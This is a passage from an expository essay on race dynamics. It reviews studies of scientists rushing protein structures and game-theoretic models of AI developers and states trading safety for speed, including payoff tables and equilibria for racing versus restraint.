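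It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may be much better at this, but a series of sensible-looking moves doesn't prove that they are.

### Scientists who fear coming second

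In many races, the competitors cannot see who is behind. Scientists often don't know whether another laboratory is working on the same problem until it publishes, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models how long a scientist in this position works before publishing. More time improves the work but makes it more likely that a rival will publish first. Important problems attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

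Structural biology offers an unusually good test. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures that were the first of their kind. They estimated each structure's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and how many papers others had already written about it.

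They counted a project as a race if a second team deposited the same or a nearly identical structure before the first team's became public. This misses rivals who gave up earlier. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the often slow work of growing a protein crystal. They measured quality by the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the proposed structure and data set aside for checking, and the number of implausible angles between atoms. These measures don't depend on whether anyone found the protein interesting.

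Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6%. Researchers finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, the difference in quality shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained significant. The difference in speed was no longer significant, so the evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for faster completion.

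Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why the structures of important proteins are of poorer quality. Hill and Stein adjusted for the structures' size and complexity, and the results changed little. They also looked at structural genomics groups, whose scientists aim to map many kinds of protein. Government funding protects these scientists from the race, and they feel less pressure to publish. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80% of other structures. Difficulty should have affected these groups just as much, but the quality of their structures fell less as importance rose.

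This comparison is persuasive but imperfect, because scientists did not join these groups at random and may have used different methods. A survey experiment by Hill and Stein partly addresses this by randomly varying how competitive an imagined project seemed. Researchers from several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks when the project seemed more competitive. Their stated intentions are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but here the two agree.

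Losing such a race rarely ends a scientist's work. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. The fear of losing some credit seems to be enough to make people rush, even when they don't face elimination.

Later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality by working out the same structures again, but this costs more than it would have cost the first team to take more time. A better structure usually requires a new experiment, and repeating a typical one costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving structures that earlier teams had rushed.

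## Models in which safety slows an AI developer down

Other teams can redo a rushed protein structure, but a carelessly built AI system might do irreversible harm. Several researchers have therefore modelled races in which a developer chooses how careful to be. Most of their models assume a safety-speed trade-off, meaning that work on safety slows a developer down. Under that assumption, being careful puts a developer at a temporary disadvantage, which it needs some slack to withstand.

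### How a lead pays for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

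A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most s − Δ, so that is the most it could expect. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore declines to overtake when

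s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win with safety just under 0.3, for an expected payoff just under 0.3, but it can expect 0.3 by letting the leader win. With an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and would drop every precaution to beat the leader. The leader can then win only if its safety is no higher than 0.2.

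Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it as a special case of a more general model and also report that the follower chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety. In the example with an enmity of 0.4, the follower chooses 0.3, which gives it exactly the leader's score. The follower loses, but its willingness to accept less safety keeps the leader from being more careful.

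The lead works as slack because the leader can give up some of its score for precautions and still stay in front. With an enmity below 1, the leader can give up more than its lead, because the follower, though able to overtake it, would rather see a rival build a fairly safe AI than win with a dangerous one. Two evenly matched teams have no slack. At any enmity above 0, they both take no precautions, and a disaster is certain.

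The Aztecs also used slack, but their investment made them stronger later. Precautions never improve a team's score and only make winning worth more.

### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little. The next table gives the results of their formulas when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

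| Teams | µ | Enmity (e) | Disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own | If all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the danger is lowest when teams don't know whether they are ahead. Such a team has an even chance of beating one rival without skimping on safety, and skimping would make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by skimping, because it would probably not have won otherwise. When all teams have full information, the danger comes from close rivals instead.

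This explains why public knowledge is safer in the top row and more dangerous in the third. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner has to be weak, so all its rivals must be weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Close rivals are more common than a field of weak teams. But when enmity and µ are both low, even a small lead lets a team choose a lot of safety, and knowing about the lead helps. Armstrong and his co-authors' general warning about information therefore has an exception in their model.

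Additional teams usually raise the risk because each team has a smaller chance of winning and the gap between the best two tends to be narrower. But if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, more teams can make the race safer, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

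In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors defended the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability by pointing out that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. A company that can compare its latest system with a rival's on the same tests knows much more.

### A race in which luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, so the race is as decisive as it can be. Emery-Xu and his co-authors relax this assumption by using the difference form of the contest success function. A team's strength is its capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race.

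Suppose two level teams both choose safety s. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by mx/4. Winning is worth se more to it than letting its rival win, so the gain is mxse/4. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it now has a more dangerous AI, which costs it x/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = 2/(me)

with a maximum of 1. At m = 2 and an enmity of 1, even level rivals are completely safe. At m = 10 they choose 0.2, and as m grows without limit their safety falls to the zero of the earlier model.

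The next table shows the chance, in the model, that the winner's AI works, whichever team wins. Enmity is set to 1, and both teams know each other's capabilities.

| Decisiveness (m) | Level teams | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 52% | 61% |
| 10 | 20% | 24% | 42% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 50% |

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less and take more precautions, while teams that discover they are level cut their precautions, and cut them much further when the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the case they illustrate, the order reverses at m = 6. That value applies to the difference formula and isn't equivalent to an m of 6 in the guns-and-butter model.

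They also conclude that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, but the last column of the table shows an exception. With a lead of 0.5, the AI is more likely to work when m has no limit than when m is 10, because at 10 luck sometimes lets the less careful follower win.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors use the atomic bomb as evidence. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and nobody could tell how much closer an extra year of work would bring them. Physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the Americans went on to test one even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war between 1940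 and 1942, which would have made its government more secretive and hurried regardless of the estimates.

A losing team can also cause a disaster, for example if both teams run dangerous tests along the way. Each team is then slowed by all of its own precautions, while part of their benefit depends on what its rival does. If both teams contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability, then teams choose only half as much safety as when only the winner's safety affects the risk, unless they were already completely safe.

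### Why safer technology may not make the race safer

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe argued in 2021 that making a technology less dangerous may not lower the total risk, because competitors can respond by taking fewer precautions. Adding one parameter to Armstrong's model shows how this can happen.

Suppose an AI built without precautions avoids disaster with probability a, and precautions remove a share s of the risk. The chance of disaster is then (1 − a)(1 − s). In Armstrong's version, a is 0. The next table keeps the lead at 0.2 and enmity at 0.4.

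| Chance that a careless AI works (a) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 48% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 16% |

When *a* rises from 0 to 20%, cutting corners becomes less dangerous for the follower. If the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the follower would overtake it. To prevent this, the leader has to halve its precautions, which raises the total risk by 10 percentage points. A larger improvement in *a* does reduce the total risk, because the leader's safety never has to fall below its lead of 0.2, where the follower cannot win even by dropping every precaution.

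Whether safer technology backfires depends on enmity. At an enmity of 1, the follower is already willing to abandon all its precautions, so making the technology safer can't tempt it any further. The leader's safety stays at 0.2, and every improvement lowers the risk. This dependence on enmity makes it hard to predict whether a particular advance in safety research will be partly wasted or even increase the risk.

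Emery-Xu and his co-authors also describe a study by Stafford's group of a race that unfolds over time. A larger gap between competitors lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high, so a lead doesn't always make a race safer. A plausible reason is that a hostile competitor far behind has little to lose by gambling, like the company that can't repay its loan with a cautious plan.

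### When careless development spreads by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory. Developers in the model copy others who earn more and occasionally try another strategy at random, rather than calculating their best reply. In the long run, some strategies become common and others nearly disappear.

Two developers at a time race for a prize B, under rules much like those Fernández Domingos and Han later used with human players. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and pays a cost c per round. An unsafe one pays nothing, moves s times as fast, and risks losing everything in a setback, with a maximum probability of p. The developers share an income b from their products each round, but an unsafe developer earns none if somebody discovers its conduct that round. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start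 safe and then copy their rival's last move.

If the prize is close, it matters far more than income along the way, so the next table omits that income. It shows average earnings per round when the speed of unsafe development is 1.5, scaled so that two safe developers earn 50 each.

| Chance of a setback (p) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
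| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 | Safe |

At a setback risk of 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as Rome and China's. At 70% it no longer is, because a developer facing a safe rival earns less by being unsafe. Unsafe play still spreads, because a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe rival, while an unsafe developer earns something against either kind.

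Han and his co-authors derive the two boundaries. When p is above 1 − 1/s, developers do better if all of them are safe, but safe play spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With a speed s of 1.5, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers drift into carelessness that leaves all of them worse off. Below 33%, they are better off racing carelessly. The harmful range grows with more than two developers, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the prize.

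If the prize is far away, income from products matters more, and the problem can reverse. With an income b of 4, a cost c of 1, a setback risk of 20%, and a 50% chance in each round that somebody discovers unsafe conduct, two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each and two safe ones only 1 each. But a developer that switches to safe conduct while its rival stays unsafe earns 1.8, mainly because it serves the whole market whenever the rival's conduct is discovered. Safe conduct therefore spreads, although both developers would earn more if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

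That advice depends on whose losses count. In the model, social welfare is the developers' average earnings. Han and his co-authors also tried versions in which a setback hits the other racers, but these still leave out people outside the race, who may find a setback risk unacceptable even if two companies accept it.

### Dividing an industry among more firms

A developer's budget is another possible source of slack. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

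Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. In a small industry, AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that builds it, despite the danger, and extra resources can act as slack that makes the result safer. Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value, and extra resources mostly speed up the race and make AGI more dangerous. The firms keep racing anyway because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them too. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

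Mergers may also reduce innovation or, as with AT&T, keep inventions off the market, so the model supports them only if the danger outweighs these losses.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why competing laboratories would develop AI faster than they would under a rule that bound them all. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability later, when it knows more about how to prevent a catastrophe.

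A laboratory accepts one more month of delay if the delay lowers its risk by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. He measures it in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks. For a racing laboratory the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. The sensitivity κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three laboratories, Gan's values give three parts:

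- 0.25% a month because laboratories prefer to have the gains sooner
- 0.50% because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds
- 7.5% because of the contest for the prize

A rule shared by all developers has to clear only the 0.25%, because the industry as a whole gains nothing when one developer wins the prize from another, and it bears all of the danger to its members. The next table shows the results. I calculated the 37 months from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are his.

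| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of catastrophe risk that separate racing from a common rule, or 91%. But if every laboratory already counts all the danger it adds, the risk starts at 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the original difference. No single figure is the contest's true share, because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the danger they add multiply each other's effects. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65%, which falls to 44% if the catastrophe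 risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, and then chooses κ to produce that result. The contest part is large mainly because it has to account for the assumed speed. If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ can reproduce that result. The 0.06% figure also makes the common rule look closer to a halt than it is, because computing power doubles every six months in the model and would be nearly 2,900 times as large by the end of the 69 months.

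The model illustrates the offsetting that Stafford and his co-authors described. If safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Racing laboratories respond by using 61% of their computing power for capability, so the risk falls only to 66%. Requiring them to devote 25% to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk to 54%. If a common rule also controlled speed, the risk would be 4%.

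One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one slows to the pace that rule would set, the others cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic, since in their model a credible promise to go slowly leads competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by easing off if the prize is large compared with the value they would keep without it, and by speeding up if the prize is relatively small.

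In Gan's model, laboratories have to pick one speed and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and resume, and find that faster progress in safety still doesn't rule out a race.

### Whether safety really costs speed

None of these models measures the trade-off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the United States and China could weaken safety practices, an argument that depends on the disadvantage being real.

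Not every precaution slows a developer down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a reader of Armstrong's paper objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition need not make AI less safe. Customers may also pay for safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that the market or the fear of regulation can create a profit motive for safety, but adds that a race may distort the calculation.

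The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on this method. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of its predecessor GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A developer that skipped this work would have had a worse product. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, but the researchers found a way to recover most of the loss.

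This success is not conclusive, because a system that follows instructions well may still cause the kind of disaster Armstrong has in mind. Better behaviour also made such systems far more useful, which presumably attracted money and competitors. Safety work that improves the product can therefore speed up the race.

Armstrong's model can include precautions that don't slow a team down. Suppose safety up to 0.3 doesn't lower a team's score. Two evenly matched teams then choose 0.3 instead of 0, and the chance of disaster falls from 100% to 70%. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.5, since a follower gains nothing by going below 0.3. But with an enmity of 0.4, the leader already chose 0.5, and these precautions change nothing. The pressure to skip a precaution depends on whether that next precaution would slow the team down. A developer may therefore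 find that most of its safety work doesn't slow it down and still be under pressure to skip the last months of testing.

How much a precaution slows a developer down also depends on whether it uses money, time or computing power. A team with spare money can hire more people to look for faults, but it can't recover a month spent waiting for trial results. Computing power falls somewhere between money and time in how easily a team can replace it. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own, so even laboratories that spend nothing on safety would learn something over time.

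Unsafe conduct could also lengthen the race, as Han and his co-authors acknowledge, but their model leaves this out. Suppose a safe team needs 100 rounds and an unsafe one 67, but the unsafe team has a 60% chance of an accident that adds 50 rounds. It would then need 97 rounds on average, only three fewer than the safe team. It would still finish well ahead 40% of the time, so a team that expected to lose might take the risk.

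## Whether racing is the best reply when disaster would hit everyone

Rome gains by arming because China bears the loss. Rome has less reason to arm if the race could ruin both of them, and researchers disagree about whether that reason can disappear entirely. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about what each competitor expects the other to do.

### How a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

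Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. If there is no risk of disaster, their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

We can now add a disaster that would reduce each developer's payoff by 10. It has a 20% chance of happening if only one developer races and a 25% chance if both do. Each developer therefore loses an average of 2 if one races and 2.5 if both do.

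| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and 2 by racing. If B races, A still does slightly better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and the developers prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag together, but any of them may run off after a hare.

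The result depends on how much A raises the chance of disaster by racing. Against a restrained rival, A raises it by 20 percentage points, so A holds back if its loss from disaster would exceed 5. Against a racing rival, A adds only 5 points, so the loss would have to exceed 20. If A added nothing to the danger of a race already under way, no loss would be large enough to make A stop alone.

When the cost is between 5 and 20, A should restrain itself only if it is confident enough that B will do the same. It needs to be 78% sure at a cost of 6, 33% sure at 10 and 11% sure at 15. A must therefore not only fear disaster but also believe that B fears it and expects A to show restraint. If B puts the cost at only 2, B still faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race. If A knows this, it will race too, even though it puts the cost at 10.

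### Two firms that can slow down at any time

Real developers can change their minds after seeing what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and each firm's capabilities grow at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and in institutions' readiness, advances at a fixed speed g < 1.

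Nothing can go wrong while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, or rate of disaster, that may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up. Before a disaster, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

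where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities and α is larger than β. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both earn more if they advance together.

The model compares full-speed racing with a strategy called pacing. Under pacing, tied firms race while they are below the threshold and match the threshold's speed once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose growth during a long pause and still be exposed to danger. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

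Two values of the hazard separate the possible results:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing together is worth the danger, and permanent pacing on the threshold is not an equilibrium.
- Above (1 − g)α, a firm can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing everywhere is not an equilibrium.

Between these values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. (If the hazard grows with distance, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same.)

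In a worked example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead, exactly on the threshold, can expect 0.345 from racing, relative to its initial rate of profit. If it slows down and the rival catches up, it can expect 0.340 when the rival keeps racing and 0.370 when the rival also slows down. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will do the same.

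Firms can also wait too long to hold back. If the hazard is 0.9 at every distance above the threshold, tied firms pause only when safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, and otherwise keep racing. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

Patience helps in this model if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms care more about the higher risks that come later. Patience made countries arm more in the guns-and-butter example with elimination because a country could eliminate its rival and then enjoy the future alone, which neither firm can do here.

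Faster safety progress also favours pacing, but it may not remove the racing equilibrium. Suppose the hazard rises by κ for each unit of distance above the threshold, with the other values unchanged.

| Speed of the safety threshold (g) | Racing only | Racing and pacing both possible | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | κ below 2.9 | 2.9 to 7.5 | Above 7.5 |
| 0.9 | κ below 2.2 | 2.2 to 4.8 | Above 4.8 |
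| Almost 1 | κ below 2 | 2 to 4 | Above 4 |

When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, they give up very little growth by slowing down. But a race also takes them only slightly above the threshold, so slowing down avoids very little danger. Because the lost growth and the avoided danger shrink together, racing can remain an equilibrium, though a much less dangerous one. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as the firms cross the threshold, fast enough safety progress eliminates the racing equilibrium.

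Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can see its rival's system only when the rival releases it, after a lag of L. The rival can race secretly during the lag and build a lead of L(1 − g) before the firm responds. Pacing can be sustained with lags of up to about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. When the hazard is above the upper boundary of 1, pacing can be sustained at any lag, so disclosure matters most when the danger is moderate. An outside evaluator who tracks a company's internal progress could shorten the lag.

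The model assumes that unreleased systems endanger nobody, which may be too optimistic. It also assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Rivals who disagreed about the threshold could each think the other was racing.

### When the shared loss cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players can each deploy AGI, which is worth V to whoever deploys it first and costs I to deploy. It works with probability π. Otherwise both players suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the players can expect

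leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Moving first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases where players deploy despite expecting a loss, and this region grows with D.

For example, suppose V is 30, I is 10 and π is 80%. The last column below adds a case that Tan's comparison leaves out, in which nobody deploys and both players get 0.

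| Cost of disaster (D) | Deploying first | Rival deploys first | Deploying pays only if the rival is at least this likely to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 30% |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 93% |

Moving first is better than moving second by 14 in both rows. But a player who waits ends up second only if the rival deploys. If the rival might not deploy, a larger disaster discourages deployment, because a player has to be much surer that its rival will deploy before accepting such a bad gamble.

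Tan says the result assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which players choose before the race begins. There, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, a firm's slowdown can affect what its rival does next. The models differ mainly in whether restraint can change the rival's behaviour, and much less in how bad a disaster would be.

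The incentive to move first also depends on the size of the prize. If the follower in the example with a D of 100 received 40% of the benefits, moving first would be worthwhile only when V exceeded 62.5. Deployment benefits the two players taken together above that same threshold. Tan therefore supports agreements to share the winner's gains, though the loser would have to trust the winner to honour them.

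### How bad a disaster must be before a state would pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. The winner causes a disaster 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Each state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, and it loses C if there is a disaster.

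Racing improves a state's score by 0.15, and the difference form of the contest success function turns the scores into chances of winning. The next table uses the formulas to show how large C must be before each state prefers to pause in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with a decisiveness of 10.

| Lead | Leader, if rival pauses | Follower, if rival pauses | Leader, if rival races | Follower, if rival races |
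|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | Any cost | 3.9 | Any cost | 17.8 |

When two states are level and one pauses, its rival can lower the chance of disaster from 12% to zero by pausing too. Pausing while the other state races lowers the chance only from 15% to 12%, because the racing state will probably win. A state must therefore fear disaster far more before it will pause alone. If the weight they put on disaster is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

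A leader that is 0.3 ahead has enough slack to pause regardless of what its rival does. But the follower then sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing until C reaches 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds for level states drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Halving the decisiveness lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a racing state is then less sure of winning.

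In the model's moratorium, both states pause, but one of them still builds superintelligence safely. A real halt would give neither state the prize while it lasted, so the threshold of 1.6 applies to a real halt only if states value the status quo as much as an even chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that the perceived cost is rising. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not whether any government puts C above the relevant threshold.

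### Whether the rival would stop

People who make the practical case for racing usually have the United States and China in mind. They claim that China will continue whatever America does, that whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead, and that an American victory would be safer. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

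They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what, but they doubt that any rival is. In 2025 they pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many developers published their models' weights. They would expect none of this in a real race to AGI. If a country starts racing because it expects its rival to race, it may convince the rival that restraint is hopeless and so bring about the race it predicted.

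Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, accepts somewhat weaker models in the meantime, and concentrates on applications. According to the summary of the essay in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If so, America has plenty of slack for precautions. But rules that add little to the cost can still cause long delays, for example if engineers have to wait for approval before each experiment.

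The strongest counterargument is that a country without enough chips may look restrained only because it can't go faster. It might race as soon as the leader paused, like the follower in the subversion case, or it might work in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that agreements need verification and strong penalties. The large computing centres used to train advanced AI are relatively easy to monitor, though more efficient algorithms could make it possible to use smaller, less visible ones.

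A state could also threaten to sabotage any rival project that goes too far, as Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but not stop progress in algorithms and hardware. If projects became well protected against cyberattacks, the threat would depend on missile strikes, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

### How long the winner's advantage would last

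Racing is much more attractive if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would give a country that advantage. Advanced AI might allow it to dominate rivals that still had today's systems, but not rivals one step behind. The leader would also have to protect its lead from theft. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and that only level 5 would stop the most capable states.

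Their payoff tables begin with a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, to account for the danger, leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Racing stops being the dominant strategy only when they also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner's advantage is doubtful. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a stag hunt.

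The argument could go further. If winning brings less, losing should also do less harm, but the payoff for restraint against a racing rival is still set at 0. If it rose above 1, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival who races.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two. It could hack its rivals' projects, seek international approval to bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy rapid growth until its rivals catch up. He thinks advocates of racing should say which of these they expect and why a government would do it. He compares these advocates to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who kept going after it became clear that Germany had no serious rival project. America's success then gave other countries a reason to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

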